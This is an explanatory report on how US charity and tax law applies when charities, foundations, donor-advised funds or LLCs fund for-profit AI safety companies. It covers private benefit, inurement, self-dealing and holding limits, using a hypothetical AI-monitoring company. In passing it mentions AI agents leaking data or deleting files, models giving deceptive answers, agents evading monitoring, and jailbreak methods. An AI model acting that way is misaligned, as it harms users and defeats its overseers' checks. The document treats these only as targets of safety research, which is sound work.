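# Charity Law and Philanthropic Funding of For-Profit AI Safety Research

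## Whose money is restricted, and what a safety company might ask for

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous behaviour, monitoring them in use, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. Universities, nonprofit institutes, large AI developers and a growing number of small companies do this work. However, much of the money donors have committed to the field is held by charities or in accounts that charities own. US law lets a charity pay a company, on conditions that depend on the kind of charity and the kind of payment.

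### Why charitable money comes with conditions

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the U.S. federal tax agency, uses "nonprofit" for a way of incorporating under state law, typically without issuing shares, and "tax exempt" for a status that the IRS grants. "Charity" here means an organisation with that status under section 501(c)(3) of the *Internal Revenue Code*, so a nonprofit is not necessarily a charity. The section covers bodies "organized and operated exclusively" for religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational purposes, for testing for public safety, and for a few other ends. No part of a charity's net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual.

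Safety research would normally qualify as scientific or educational. "Testing for public safety" is a poor category for a group that evaluates AI models, even though it seems a closer fit. The IRS's *Exemption requirements* states that donors cannot deduct gifts to organisations in that class, and section 170(c)(2)(B) does not include the phrase in its list of purposes on which a private foundation may spend.

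The conditions are partly in exchange for two tax advantages. A charity pays no income tax on most of what it receives and earns, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their own taxable income. If a donor's deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a $2 million gift costs the donor $1.3 million. The Treasury forgoes the other $700,000, so other taxpayers have an interest in where that money goes.

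An older source of restriction is the law of trusts. A private trust has named beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for misusing the assets, but a trust for "the advancement of science" has none. English courts therefore let the Crown's attorney general represent the public, and American states inherited the arrangement, according to a draft restatement of charity law from the American Law Institute, excerpted in The ALI Adviser. *Charities Regulation 101*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that a state attorney general can now take a charity's directors to court for breach of duty and, in most states, seek to dissolve the organisation. But an attorney general may not substitute personal judgement for the directors' on matters within their discretion, so one who would have preferred another cause has little basis to challenge a board that decides, after proper inquiry,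 to fund interpretability.

These rules all concern how the money is used, and none of them limits a charity to paying other charities. According to *Can a Private Foundation Make Grants to Organizations Other Than Public Charities?*, a note for grantmakers by the law firm Foley & Lardner, a foundation may fund any organisation for a genuine charitable purpose if it follows "expenditure responsibility", a set of checks, written terms and reports.

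### The kinds of funder

Every 501(c)(3) organisation is a private foundation, the stricter class of charity, unless it fits an exception. The IRS's *Private foundations* lists the main exceptions: institutions such as hospitals and universities, organisations with broad public support, and those that actively support such organisations. Charities that fit an exception are public charities. No regulation prescribes the steps a public charity must follow to pay a company, but it must still make sure that the money serves charitable purposes. The Council on Foundations' *Corporate Foundations and Grants to Non-Charities*, guidance from a membership body for grantmakers, suggests that public charities follow most of the foundation procedure anyway to create a paper trail.

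A private foundation usually gets its money from one source, such as a family or a company, and spends it mainly through grants. Because there is no wider group of donors to monitor foundations, Congress imposed five restrictions on them. A foundation may not deal with its insiders, must pay out a minimum each year (roughly 5% of its assets), may not hold too much of any one business, may not make investments that endanger its purposes, and may not spend on anything outside those purposes. It also pays a tax on its investment income.

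Excise taxes, which work as fines, enforce these restraints in two steps. Under section 4945, the tax on forbidden spending in the U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, a foundation that paid a company $2 million without the required procedure would owe 20% of the payment, or $400,000. A manager who agreed to the payment knowing that it was forbidden would personally owe 5%, capped at $10,000 per payment. This first tax applies automatically, but according to the IRS's *Private foundation excise taxes*, the agency can set it aside for any violation except dealing with insiders if the foundation had reasonable cause, did not wilfully neglect the rules, and corrected the violation in time. A foundation that fails to correct the payment faces a second tax of 100%, here another $2 million. According to PolicyRisk, an online edition of the code, correcting means recovering the money if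 possible, or taking whatever other steps the Treasury prescribes. Recovery may be hard once a start-up has spent the money on salaries, which is one reason foundations take care over the paperwork beforehand.

A donor-advised fund, or DAF, is an account inside a public charity called the sponsor. The Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* quotes the 2006 statutory definition, under which the account is identified with the donor's contributions, the sponsor owns and controls it, and the donor expects to advise on grants and investments. The donor takes the tax deduction on the day of the gift and cannot take the gift back. The sponsor decides how the money is used, even though donors often speak of "my DAF", so a company that persuades a donor still needs the sponsor's approval. The sponsor also faces its own excise taxes on improper payments,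 and the IRS (2023) proposed detailed regulations on this subject.

Some wealthy donors give through a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business entity that they own, instead of a charity. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did so in 2015 with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. An LLC can buy a stake of any size in a company, hold it for as long as its owners like, lobby, and hand its assets back to them. Dana Brakman Reiser, a scholar of nonprofit law, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2018 that owners lose less tax relief this way than one might expect, because they get a deduction when the LLC gives to a charity, though not when they put money into the LLC. Her argument holds for an LLC that mostly funds charities, but much less for one that funds companies, because, as the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative* points out, owners can never claim a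 charitable deduction for money that the LLC gives to or invests in a for-profit business. On $2 million, at the rate assumed above, they would give up $700,000 of tax relief.

An individual paying from a personal bank account is in much the same position. The donor has already paid tax on the money, gets no charitable deduction for giving it to a company, and doesn't need anyone's permission.

One funder may use several of these routes at once. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work called Open Philanthropy until 2025, recommends grants that several separate entities pay. Its *Our Structure* lists a public charity, donor-advised funds, a private foundation called Good Ventures, and a "social welfare organization", a tax-exempt body that can lobby more than a charity can, but whose donors generally get no tax deduction. The staff who investigate grants work for an LLC that makes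 no grants. A company might therefore talk to the same programme officer throughout but face quite different terms depending on which entity signs the agreement.

### What a for-profit safety company is

A for-profit safety company sells something that its founders believe makes AI less dangerous, and its owners can profit if it does well. A recent example is Apollo Research, which tests leading AI models for scheming and other dangerous behaviour. It began as a project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to others. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), with a new team building tools to monitor AI coding agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price an outside firm had assessed. It also expected philanthropy to keep paying for its governance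 and part of its research.

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, set out the reasoning in a personal post, *The case for AGI safety products*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) He argues that paying customers give quick feedback and real-world data, and that investors tend to move faster than foundations, which matters if automated safety research comes to need tens of millions of dollars of computing. The argument depends on whether what customers will pay for is close enough to what reduces extreme risks. Where it is not, Hobbhahn considers such companies "an actively bad idea". One reader objected that a good monitor may mainly make AI more reliable, and so more profitable to deploy. Hobbhahn accepted that monitors might make commercial uses of AI more effective but judged the risk low. A charitable funder faces the same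 overlap, since research that helps everyone may also improve the company's product.

The PBC form does not settle the matter. Delaware, where many start-ups incorporate, defines a PBC in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* as "a for-profit corporation" whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects. The statute's examples of a public benefit include "charitable", "educational" and "scientific" effects. These words also appear in the tax code, so a founder might conclude that a PBC is close to being a charity.

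For tax purposes, a PBC is a for-profit company, not a charity. It pays corporate income tax, may distribute its profits, and cannot offer donors a deduction. Its charter's commitment to a public benefit is also much harder to enforce than a charity's duties. The directors owe no duty to the people the company means to benefit. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over the balancing requirement. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require wider disclosure.

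The PBC form also doesn't seem to put investors off. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose *About Us* page describes it as a PBC, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, someone at Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, reported that no investor in its first round had seemed to care that it was a PBC. PBC status alone therefore gives a charity very little to rely on, and the charity has to look at the particular project and write its own protections into the agreement.

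### The payments on offer

A company with a research project in mind could ask for money in any of these ways:

- A grant pays for a stated purpose and gives the funder no shares and no repayment. Start-ups call this non-dilutive money, because the existing owners keep their whole stake.
- A contract for services buys something the funder needs, such as an evaluation or a dataset, at a fair price.
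- A program-related investment (PRI) is a foundation's loan, share purchase or guarantee with a charitable primary purpose and no significant aim of making money.
- An ordinary investment buys shares or lends money for a financial return, perhaps with the mission in mind as well.
- A grant through a DAF comes from the sponsor on the donor's recommendation.
- Personal money comes from an individual or an LLC as a gift, a purchase or an investment.

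The table shows which of these a funder of each kind can use to pay a company.

| Funder | Grant | Contract for services | PRI or similar | Ordinary investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Yes, for a charitable purpose | Yes, at a fair price | Yes, though the PRI rules are written for foundations | Yes, with prudence |
| Private foundation | Yes, with expenditure responsibility | Yes, at a fair price | Yes, with expenditure responsibility | Yes, within limits on risk and size of stake |
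| DAF | Yes, if the sponsor agrees and exercises expenditure responsibility | Unusual, as the sponsor would be the customer | If the sponsor offers it | If the sponsor offers it |
| LLC | Yes, without a deduction | Yes | Yes, but the label has no tax effect | Yes |
| Individual | Yes, without a deduction | Yes | Yes, but the label has no tax effect | Yes |

Hobbhahn's post also raises the idea of a hybrid, in which a funder pays for six months of exploration and the money later turns into shares if the project becomes a company or a donation if it becomes a nonprofit. A charity that tried this would not know at the outset which column of the table applied, so it would have to draft the agreement to cover both.

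### An example company

An imaginary Delaware PBC sells software for monitoring AI models. Businesses install it to catch AI agents that, for example, leak data or delete files they should leave alone. The company spends $5 million a year. Customers cover $3.5 million of that, and investors cover the rest. Its charter names "reducing the risk of harm from advanced AI systems" as its public benefit.

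It now wants $2 million for a two-year interpretability project. Its researchers would search openly available language models for internal signals that appear shortly before a deceptive answer, then check whether the same signals appear in other models. Three researchers would cost $1.3 million, computing $550,000, and outside review and administration $150,000. The project would cost $1 million a year, equal to a fifth of the company's current annual spending. The company's customers have not asked for the project, and its investors do not want to pay for it.

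The company would publish its papers, research code and test data under a free licence within six months of each result, including negative results. It would keep the source code of its commercial software, its customers' data, and any patents on features it developed with its own money. The company and its competitors could all build the published methods into their products, but the company's engineers would have seen the results up to six months before anyone else.

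Two founders each own 30% of the shares. Venture capital funds hold 25%, employees 10%, and one wealthy individual the last 5%. No charity owns any. To begin with, assume that none of these shareholders has given money to the funder, helps run it, or is related to anyone who does.

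## Showing that the research serves the public and not the company

The example company would publish what it learns about deceptive models, but the same findings could improve the software it sells. A charitable funder has to decide whether it can still fund the project. Under US tax law, the work must be research in the public interest, and any benefit to the company must be incidental to the public benefit. Both tests apply to public charities, private foundations and DAF sponsors.

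Most of the authorities concern whether an organisation deserves 501(c)(3) status in the first place, but they still matter to a grantmaker because its money must go to the same purposes. The Treasury's rules on forbidden spending by private foundations usually treat a payment as non-charitable if an organisation that did mainly that kind of work would lose its exemption. A public charity has a little more room, because the Treasury Department's *Sec. 1.501(c)(3)-1*, the regulation that defines the exempt purposes, allows an "insubstantial part" of a charity's activities to fall outside them. A large public charity is therefore unlikely to lose its status over one non-charitable grant.

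### Research in the public interest

Under that regulation, research counts as "scientific" only if it serves a scientific purpose, but it can be basic or applied. An interpretability project can therefore aim at something as practical as catching a deceptive model. The research must also be in the public interest, which a funder can show in any of three ways:

- The researchers make the results, including any patents, copyrights, processes and formulae, available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis".
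- They do the work for the US government, a state or a local authority.
- The research aims to benefit the public. The regulation's examples include finding a cure for a disease, helping to educate university students in science, and obtaining scientific information and publishing it.

An AI safety project will usually rely on publication. A confidential evaluation for a US agency could qualify under the government route, but the regulation does not mention foreign governments, so work for the UK's AI Security Institute would have to qualify another way. A funder might also compare preventing an AI disaster with curing a disease, though no ruling seems to support the comparison.

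The regulation excludes activities "ordinarily carried on as an incident to commercial or industrial operations", such as routine product testing or equipment design. *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), a published IRS statement of how the law applies to a given set of facts, applies this exclusion to skilled scientific work. A nonprofit ran clinical drug tests that pharmaceutical companies needed to get their products approved. The companies chose the drugs and provided all the nonprofit's income, though the results were freely available for publication in journals. The IRS refused exemption because it regarded clinical testing as a normal part of a drug company's business, however well qualified the testers, and held that the work mainly served the manufacturers. It also held that the work was not "testing for public safety", because a drug awaiting approval was not yet a consumer product.

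For the example company, this means separating its research from its commercial work. Searching openly available models for signs of deception looks like research. Checking a new release of the company's own software, or building a dashboard for its customers, is ordinary commercial work. If the same three people do both, the grant should pay only for the time they spend on the research.

### How much the company must publish, and when

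The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) gives the fullest guidance on publication. It concerns a scientific charity that did research under contract for companies, which paid for the work and owned any resulting patents. The IRS accepted projects as research in the public interest when the charity published the results during the work or soon after it ended, waiting only for the company to apply for patents. It classed projects as a business unrelated to the charity's purpose when the charity agreed to publish nothing so that the company could keep its processes secret, or to wait while the company put off its patent application to control the timing of disclosure.

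The IRS requires publication to be "adequate and timely". It is adequate if it discloses substantially everything about the results that would be useful to the interested public, so a patent alone is not enough. It is timely if it comes as soon as reasonably possible without endangering the patents.

The ruling does not set a number of months. The example company's six-month limit would probably be acceptable if the researchers needed the time to check and write up their results, or if a patent application was under way. It would be much harder to defend if the company used those months to build the findings into its product before competitors saw them. The funder could ask for publication within, say, 60 days of a finished result, with a longer delay only for a named patent application. It should also ask whether outsiders could reproduce the results without the company's private software,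 because if they couldn't, the company would be holding back something useful.

The ruling allows companies to own patents, but it is less help to a grant recipient because the companies in the ruling had paid for the research. A funder that let the recipient keep exclusive patents on grant-funded work would be giving away what those companies had to buy. The example company avoids this problem by keeping only the patents on features it develops with its own money, as long as the agreement clearly separates that work from the funded work.

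Safety research also produces results that may be too dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get past a model's safeguards. In 1976 the IRS considered only secrecy for business reasons, not secrecy to protect the public, and no ruling appears to apply the publication test to AI safety. A cautious agreement would have an independent reviewer, not the company, approve any decision to withhold a result, and would give qualified outside researchers access on equal terms.

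Publishing all the research may not be enough. *Rev. Rul. 69-632* (1969) concerned an industry association that paid universities and research institutes to find new uses for the industry's products. The association published the results and licensed any patents royalty-free to every applicant that met its quality standards. The IRS still refused it charitable status. A committee of its members had chosen the projects, the members' aim was to sell more, and the public's benefit was secondary. The IRS still seems to rely on the ruling, since a summary by Ezel, a tax-research website, lists it among the key authorities for the IRS's *Determination Letter 202514008* (2025), which turned down a blockchain standards coalition.

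A funder therefore needs to know who chose the research question and why. The example company's customers have not asked for the interpretability project, and its investors do not want to pay for it. This is good evidence that the company did not choose the project to increase sales, and the funder should keep it on file.

### When a private benefit is incidental

The second test comes from the regulation's requirement that a charity serve "a public rather than a private interest". *Private Benefit Under IRC 501(c)(3)*, a training text for IRS staff by Megosh, Scollick and colleagues, explains that a private benefit must be a by-product of the benefit to the public (incidental in kind) and insubstantial compared with the public benefit of the same activity (incidental in amount). The charity's other work does not count, so a foundation could not use its spending on malaria to justify a grant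 that mainly enriched a company.

The standard example of an acceptable by-product is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 70-186* (1970). An organisation treated the water and removed algae from a large lake that the public used heavily and that had public beaches and boat ramps. Lakefront property owners, who were among the organisation's donors, also benefited. The IRS granted exemption because the benefits went principally to the public and nobody could have improved the lake without helping those owners. Megosh and colleagues describe a 1975 ruling in which the IRS refused exemption to a group formed by the residents of a single city block. The group paid the city to plant trees on the block and organised litter picking, and only people who lived, owned property or ran a business there could join. The IRS refused because the main effect was to improve the members' own property.

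A nonprofit that gives a company a large benefit can be refused tax exemption even if the public values its cause. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-206* (1976) concerned a commercial radio station that had announced it would drop classical music because it was losing money. Local people formed a nonprofit to save the programmes. It found sponsors for the station, urged the public to buy from those sponsors, sought subscriptions to the station's programme guide and handed out bumper stickers. The station had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and most of the nonprofit's support came from the general public. The IRS agreed that preserving classical music on the air was an educational purpose, but it refused exemption because the campaign raised the station's revenue and made its airtime more valuable. As Megosh and colleagues point out, the nonprofit paid the station nothing but provided services that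 the station would otherwise have had to buy.

The leading court case is the U.S. Tax Court's *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989). The academy was a full-time school for people who wanted to run political campaigns. It grew out of a training programme of the National Republican Congressional Committee, an association of Republican members of the House of Representatives. The committee gave the academy furniture and computers, and its executive director was one of the academy's three original directors. Applicants did not have to declare a party, but the academy asked for at least two political references.

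The academy's teaching was real education. The academy also argued that the private-benefit rule covered only benefits to an organisation's insiders, and that Republican candidates were not insiders. The court rejected this reading of the rule. Benefits to insiders fall under the separate ban on private inurement, but a charity can also lose its exemption through "nonincidental benefits conferred on disinterested persons", meaning outsiders. Megosh and colleagues conclude that the school's true purpose was to supply Republican candidates with trained staff, and that a non-partisan school would probably have qualified. They compare the school with a course for bank employees that the IRS approved in 1968. That course was open to staff from any bank in the area, and the IRS would have refused one limited to the staff of a single bank.

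The students were a suitable group for a charity to teach, but the benefit then passed to one party. A published research paper can have the same defect if only one company can use it, for instance because it describes the internals of a model that nobody else can examine.

Judging the amount of a benefit is less precise. IRS staff look at how many parties gain and whether they form a small group, and Megosh and colleagues advise that the more exactly a private benefit can be measured, the more likely it is to be a problem. The example company would receive $1 million a year but spend most of it on wages and computing for the project. The funder should look at what the company would have left afterwards: any head start, exclusive rights, or savings on work it would have paid for anyway. If the company had already budgeted $600,000 for similar research, a grant for the same work would free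 that money for sales or product development, and the benefit could be measured from the company's accounts.

### Whether the test is too vague

The law professor John Colombo's *In Search of Private Benefit* (2006) criticises the doctrine as unclear. The Land Trust Alliance's *Private Vs. Public Benefit*, an outline for conservation charities, describes the subject as a conundrum that has "successfully withstood fifty years of efforts at explication". Megosh and colleagues, writing for the officials who apply the test, admit that it is difficult to apply and that a benefit may be incidental on one set of facts but not on another.

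The lake and radio station cases show that a private benefit is not excused just because it is unavoidable. The IRS excused the benefit to the lakefront owners on that ground. It did not excuse the benefit to the radio station, even though nobody could have kept classical music on that station without helping it.

One way to reconcile the two rulings is to ask how the benefit reached the public. Swimmers got cleaner water directly from the organisation's work, whatever happened to the price of lakefront houses, while listeners got their music only if the station earned enough to keep broadcasting. A funder could therefore ask whether the public would still benefit if the company closed the day after the project ended. Published methods would remain available, whereas an improvement to a private product might disappear with the company. The IRS has not adopted this test as a rule, but it fits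 both rulings and is easy to apply to a research proposal.

There are also good reasons to keep the test loose. A rule limited to insiders would have allowed the campaign academy to pass. A rule based only on whether prices were fair would have missed *est of Hawaii*, a 1979 case quoted by Megosh and colleagues, in which the Tax Court held that for-profit companies had benefited substantially from a nonprofit's operation whether or not its payments were excessive. A fixed percentage limit would be no easier to apply to AI safety, where nobody can reliably value the public's share of the benefit. But with a loose test, a funder with an unusual project cannot be sure in advance that the project will pass. The funder can improve its position by writing strong terms on publication and access into the agreement.

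### What an open licence proves

The IRS has often declined to treat an open licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change a piece of software, as convincing evidence of public benefit. In July 2025 it refused exemption to a group that studied internet censorship and wrote free software to get around it (IRS, 2025). It compared the group's research and development to the routine work of a commercial software company, and held that publishing the source code made no difference. It also objected that anyone could use the software for any purpose, and that businesses would otherwise have had to write or buy their own. GiftLaw's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026) reproduces a similar refusal to a group that wrote free patches for mobile apps.

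A company's ownership of the results can make it harder to show that research serves the public. In the IRS's *Determination Letter 202405013* (2024), an association used public donations to support a free operating system, but a for-profit company owned the copyrights. The IRS concluded that the association's work substantially benefited that company.

The decision closest to AI safety seems to be the IRS's *Determination Letter 202422013* (2024), on a nonprofit that ran free AI programming competitions and released its competition software as open source. A company hosted the contests on its platform, its parent company provided most of the prize money, and sponsors gained publicity and access to possible recruits. The IRS found that the competitions served the private interests of sponsors and participants. It also rejected the argument that better AI code would help everyone, reasoning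 that "the general public is not a defined charitable class".

Critics think the IRS has misunderstood open-source software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made that complaint after the IRS took nearly five years to deny tax exemption to the Yorba Foundation, which wrote free desktop programs. A Bloomberg Tax opinion article, *Open-Source Coders Who Benefit the Public Should Be Tax-Exempt* (2025), urges the IRS to recognise free software as charitable when it serves an educational, civic or public infrastructure purpose. A more moderate commentary, *More 501(c)(3) Rejections*, argues that groups with a strong link to charity, education or science should qualify, but that groups whose work mainly helps commercial firms should not. The courts have not settled the matter. The law firm Stradley Ronon's *IRS Continues to Close Open Source Software Out of Tax Exempt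 Universe* (2025) notes that changing the IRS's position may require new guidance or a rejected group willing to go to the Tax Court.

A funder has less reason to worry about these letters than a new software charity does. Each letter applies to one applicant, and nobody may cite it as precedent. The letters also concern organisations that mainly produced software or competitions, not research findings. Their demand for a needy class of users is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which treats publication to "the interested public" as enough for scientific research. Still, a careful funder would make the findings the main thing the grant pays for and include the code so that others can check and reuse them. An agreement that promised only "an open-source toolkit" would invite comparison with a software company.

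### Four projects under the test

No IRS ruling or court decision appears to address AI safety research, so the answers for the following projects are based on analogy. A lawyer could reasonably disagree with some of these answers.

Open interpretability tools, such as those in the example company's project, have the strongest claim to serve the public. The company would publish scientific findings, and its competitors could use the methods on the same terms as everyone else. That claim would fail if the company gave the tools only to its customers, barred competitors from using them, or held them back until its next product launch. Free access for academic researchers alone would not be enough, because the regulation refers to availability to the public. Spending most of the money on polishing the tools and supporting their users would also weaken the claim, since software companies do that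 in the ordinary course of business.

A grant to improve a closed monitoring product would probably fail. Suppose the example company wanted the $2 million to make its own software catch more misbehaving agents, and planned to keep the code secret. Better monitoring could protect people who never buy the product, but the company would own something more valuable and the public would benefit mainly through its sales, much as the radio listeners did. Giving researchers free access would let them study the product, but the company would still gain the most from it. Publishing the test results would add some public knowledge, though the drug-testing ruling suggests that this is not enough on its own. Releasing the whole product under an open licence would remove much of the private advantage, but probably also the company's business, and the IRS might still treat the work as ordinary software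 development.

The funder could instead pay for a separate study of how AI agents evade monitoring. The researchers would test several companies' products and publish their methods and data. A foundation that wanted to support the product itself might consider an investment with conditions on public access, as in the Treasury's example of a program-related investment in a drug company.

An evaluation of one developer's model is harder to judge. Suppose a charity pays a company $300,000 to look for dangerous behaviour in a model that a large developer is about to release. If the developer chooses the tests, receives a private report and uses it to support the launch, the work closely resembles drug testing for a manufacturer. The developer also gets a free service that it might otherwise have bought.

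Publication would help, but the drug companies' results could be published too. The funder would also need to change who controls the work, so that the evaluator chooses the questions and the developer cannot veto the report. The case would be stronger still if the project compared several developers' models or produced a new way of measuring a danger, with an open licence for the method and free access for researchers to check the results. Publishing every test question could let developers train their models to pass, so the evaluator might withhold some and share them with other qualified evaluators on equal terms. If a US agency commissioned the evaluation, the project might qualify through the government route even if the report were confidential.

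The most difficult case is alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) inside a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable models). The research may be excellent and could greatly benefit the public, but the developer has commercial reasons to want obedient models, can often afford the work itself, and may be the only organisation able to use the results. A freely available paper about a model that outsiders cannot examine would mostly help one company, just as the campaign academy mostly helped one party.

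To change that answer, the laboratory would have to repeat its main results on openly available models, release the code and data under an open licence, and give outside researchers free access to the versions of its own model that it studied. Its product teams should not see the findings before the public does. The funder would also want evidence that the laboratory would not have done the work anyway, because the IRS treated saved research costs as a commercial advantage in its 2025 letter. A narrow project on those terms might pass, but general support for the laboratory's alignment team probably would not. It may be simpler to pay a university or a nonprofit institute to do the research and ask the laboratory for free access to its model.

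## Keeping founders, donors and managers from gaining

A research grant can pass the private-benefit test and still break the law if an insider, meaning someone close to the funder, gains from it. The example company's $2 million project could raise this problem if the company's founders sat on the funder's board, or if the funder's main donor owned a large block of the company's shares. One ban on insider gains applies to all charitable funders, and the other rules depend on whether the funder is a public charity or a private foundation.

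### The ban on private inurement

Courts apply the ban on earnings going to a "private shareholder or individual" to insiders, people with the kind of power over the charity that an owner or manager would have. Unlike outsiders, insiders may not gain even incidentally. A charity can still pay them a fair wage or a fair price, because it gets equal value in return. If a founder of the example company also ran the charity, and the charity knowingly paid the company $50,000 more than its research was worth, the charity would put its exemption at risk even if the research was excellent.

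The leading case on who counts as an insider is *United Cancer Council Inc. v. Commissioner* (1999), in which Judge Richard Posner wrote the opinion for a federal appeals court. In 1984 the United Cancer Council, a charity that promoted cancer prevention, had an annual budget of $35,000 and was close to bankruptcy. It hired a fundraising company, Watson & Hughey, which agreed to pay the initial costs of a mail campaign. In return, the company became the charity's only fundraiser for five years and co-owner of the resulting donor list, which the charity could not sell or rent out. The company sent 80 million letters, which raised $28.8 million. The campaign cost $26.5 million, leaving $2.3 million for cancer patients and research.

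The IRS revoked the charity's exemption, arguing that the contract was so one-sided that the fundraiser had in effect taken control. The Tax Court agreed, but the appeals court reversed because the fundraiser had not helped to create the charity, had no ties to its board, and had negotiated at arm's length. Posner accepted that someone who really controls a charity can be an insider without holding a formal position, but he did not count driving a hard bargain with a desperate customer as control. When the contract expired, the board switched to another fundraiser, which it could hardly have done if Watson & Hughey had been in charge. Posner also worried that the IRS's approach would hurt new and small charities most, because they tend to pay the highest prices for fundraising.

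The charity's win was only partial, because the court sent the case back for the Tax Court to decide whether the contract gave the fundraiser too much private benefit. Posner imagined a charity so careless that it paid twice what the fundraiser would have accepted. About $13 million would then have been a gift to the fundraiser, and the IRS could argue that the charity was serving the fundraiser. The two sides later settled, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so the Tax Court never decided the question.

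An unrelated safety company does not become an insider just by negotiating generous terms, though the funder must still be able to justify the price. That would change if the company's chief executive were choosing the charity's grants, with or without a title at the charity.

### Overpaying insiders at a public charity

Revoking a charity's exemption harms the people it serves, possibly without penalizing the insider. In 1996 Congress added a tax on the insider. Section 4958, in the U.S. Code's *Private Foundations; and Certain Other Tax-Exempt Organizations*, applies when a public charity gives a disqualified person more than it gets back, a difference called the "excess benefit".

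A disqualified person here is anyone who was able to exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years. Their family members count too, as does any company in which these people together hold more than 35% of the votes. Large donors do not count automatically, but the size of their gifts is evidence of influence.

Suppose both founders of the example company are directors of a public charity. Together they own 60% of the company, so the company is a disqualified person. The charity pays it $2 million for research worth $1.6 million. The excess benefit is $400,000, and the company owes a 25% tax on it, or $100,000. It must also repay the $400,000 with interest. If it doesn't repay in time, it owes a further tax of 200%, or $800,000. Managers who approved the payment knowing it was excessive owe 10%, which would be $40,000, but the code caps their total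 at $20,000 per transaction. In a serious case, the IRS can also revoke the charity's exemption.

A public charity may therefore do business with its own directors at a fair price. Treasury regulations protect such a deal if board members with no stake in it approve it in advance, compare the price with similar transactions, and record their reasons at the time. The IRS must then produce evidence that the price was too high, instead of the insider having to prove that it was fair.

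### Self-dealing at a private foundation

Section 4941 bans most sales, leases and loans between a private foundation and its disqualified persons, even at a fair price, and any use of the foundation's assets for their benefit. A donor could give shares to the foundation but would break the rule by selling them to it at half their value, although the foundation would gain from the sale.

The main disqualified persons are:

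- Substantial contributors, meaning anyone who has given more than $5,000 if that is also more than 2% of everything the foundation has received.
- The foundation's managers, including its directors and trustees.
- Owners of more than 20% of a business that is a substantial contributor.
- The spouses, ancestors, children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren of all these people, and the spouses of those descendants.
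- Companies in which these people together hold more than 35% of the votes.

Brothers and sisters are not on this list, although they are on the list for public charities. A foundation could therefore fund a safety company run by its donor's sister without self-dealing, as long as no disqualified person benefits in some other way. The board would still have a conflict of interest to manage.

The disqualified person pays 10% of the amount involved for each year, or part of a year, until the parties undo the deal. A manager who knowingly took part owes 5%, up to $20,000 per act. If nobody corrects the deal in time, the disqualified person owes another 200%, and a manager who refuses to help correct it owes 50%, again up to $20,000.

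One of the exceptions allows a foundation to pay a reasonable amount for "personal services" that it needs. The regulations give legal work, investment advice and banking as examples. A foundation would take a considerable risk by relying on this exception to buy $2 million of research from its donor's company.

This strict rule means the IRS doesn't have to check the price of every transaction, but it also blocks deals that would help the foundation. A public charity could make the same deals if it kept proper records.

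### How much of a company a foundation may own

In 1969 Congress also set out to stop wealthy families from using foundations to keep control of their businesses. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4943* limits a foundation and its disqualified persons to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock, so if the disqualified persons hold 12%, the foundation may hold up to 8%. The foundation may also hold unlimited non-voting shares, as long as the disqualified persons together hold no more than 20% of the voting stock.

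The combined limit rises to 35% if the foundation can show that outsiders have effective control of the company. The IRS defines effective control as the power to direct the company's management and policies, whether or not anyone uses it. In *Rev. Rul. 81-111* (1981), the IRS accepted that a foundation could meet this test by showing that an unrelated person or a cohesive group of outsiders held control.

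A foundation has no excess holdings if it and its related foundations together hold no more than 2% of the company's votes and no more than 2% of the value of all its shares, however much the donor owns.

Indirect holdings count in proportion. If a donor has a 40% interest in a venture fund that owns 25% of a company, the donor counts as owning 10% of the company. A foundation therefore has to ask its insiders what they own. The Federal Regulations' *Imposition of Tax on Excess Business Holdings of Private Foundations* gives the example of a foundation that sends them a questionnaire about their own and their relatives' holdings. If a disqualified person's purchase of shares pushes the total over the limit, the foundation generally has 90 days from when it knew, or should have known, of the purchase to sell enough of its own shares to get back within the limit.

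If a gift or bequest takes a foundation over the limit, it has five years to sell the excess, but it gets no such period if it buys too many shares itself. The IRS can allow another five years for an unusually large gift of diverse or complicated holdings. To get the extension, the foundation must show that it tried to sell and could not do so except at a price well below market value. It must also send a plan for the sale to the IRS and the state attorney general.

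The tax on excess business holdings is 10% of their value each tax year, measured on the day the excess was greatest. A foundation that still has the excess when the IRS assesses the tax, or formally notifies it that tax is due, owes another 200%. These limits also cover donor-advised funds, but not most public charities. Under Treasury regulations, program-related investments do not count as business holdings, so a foundation can exceed the 20% limit if the purchase qualifies as one.

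### A donor with 15% of the example company

Suppose the wealthy individual who owns 5% of the example company owns 15% instead, and is also the main donor to a private foundation. The foundation wants to buy 10% of the company for $2 million, which values the company at $20 million. All shares carry votes, and the percentages are those after the purchase. The two founders have no ties to the donor or the foundation and still hold more than half the votes.

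Under the normal limit, the foundation may own only 5%, because its donor already has 15%. The other 5%, worth $1 million, would be excess. The foundation would owe $100,000 for each tax year, and $2 million more if it still held the excess at the end of the period. It could avoid this by taking half its stake in non-voting shares. It also has a good case for the 35% limit, which is well above the combined 25%, since the founders run the company and can outvote everyone else. The foundation should collect evidence of the founders' control before it buys, because it has to satisfy the IRS that they have it.

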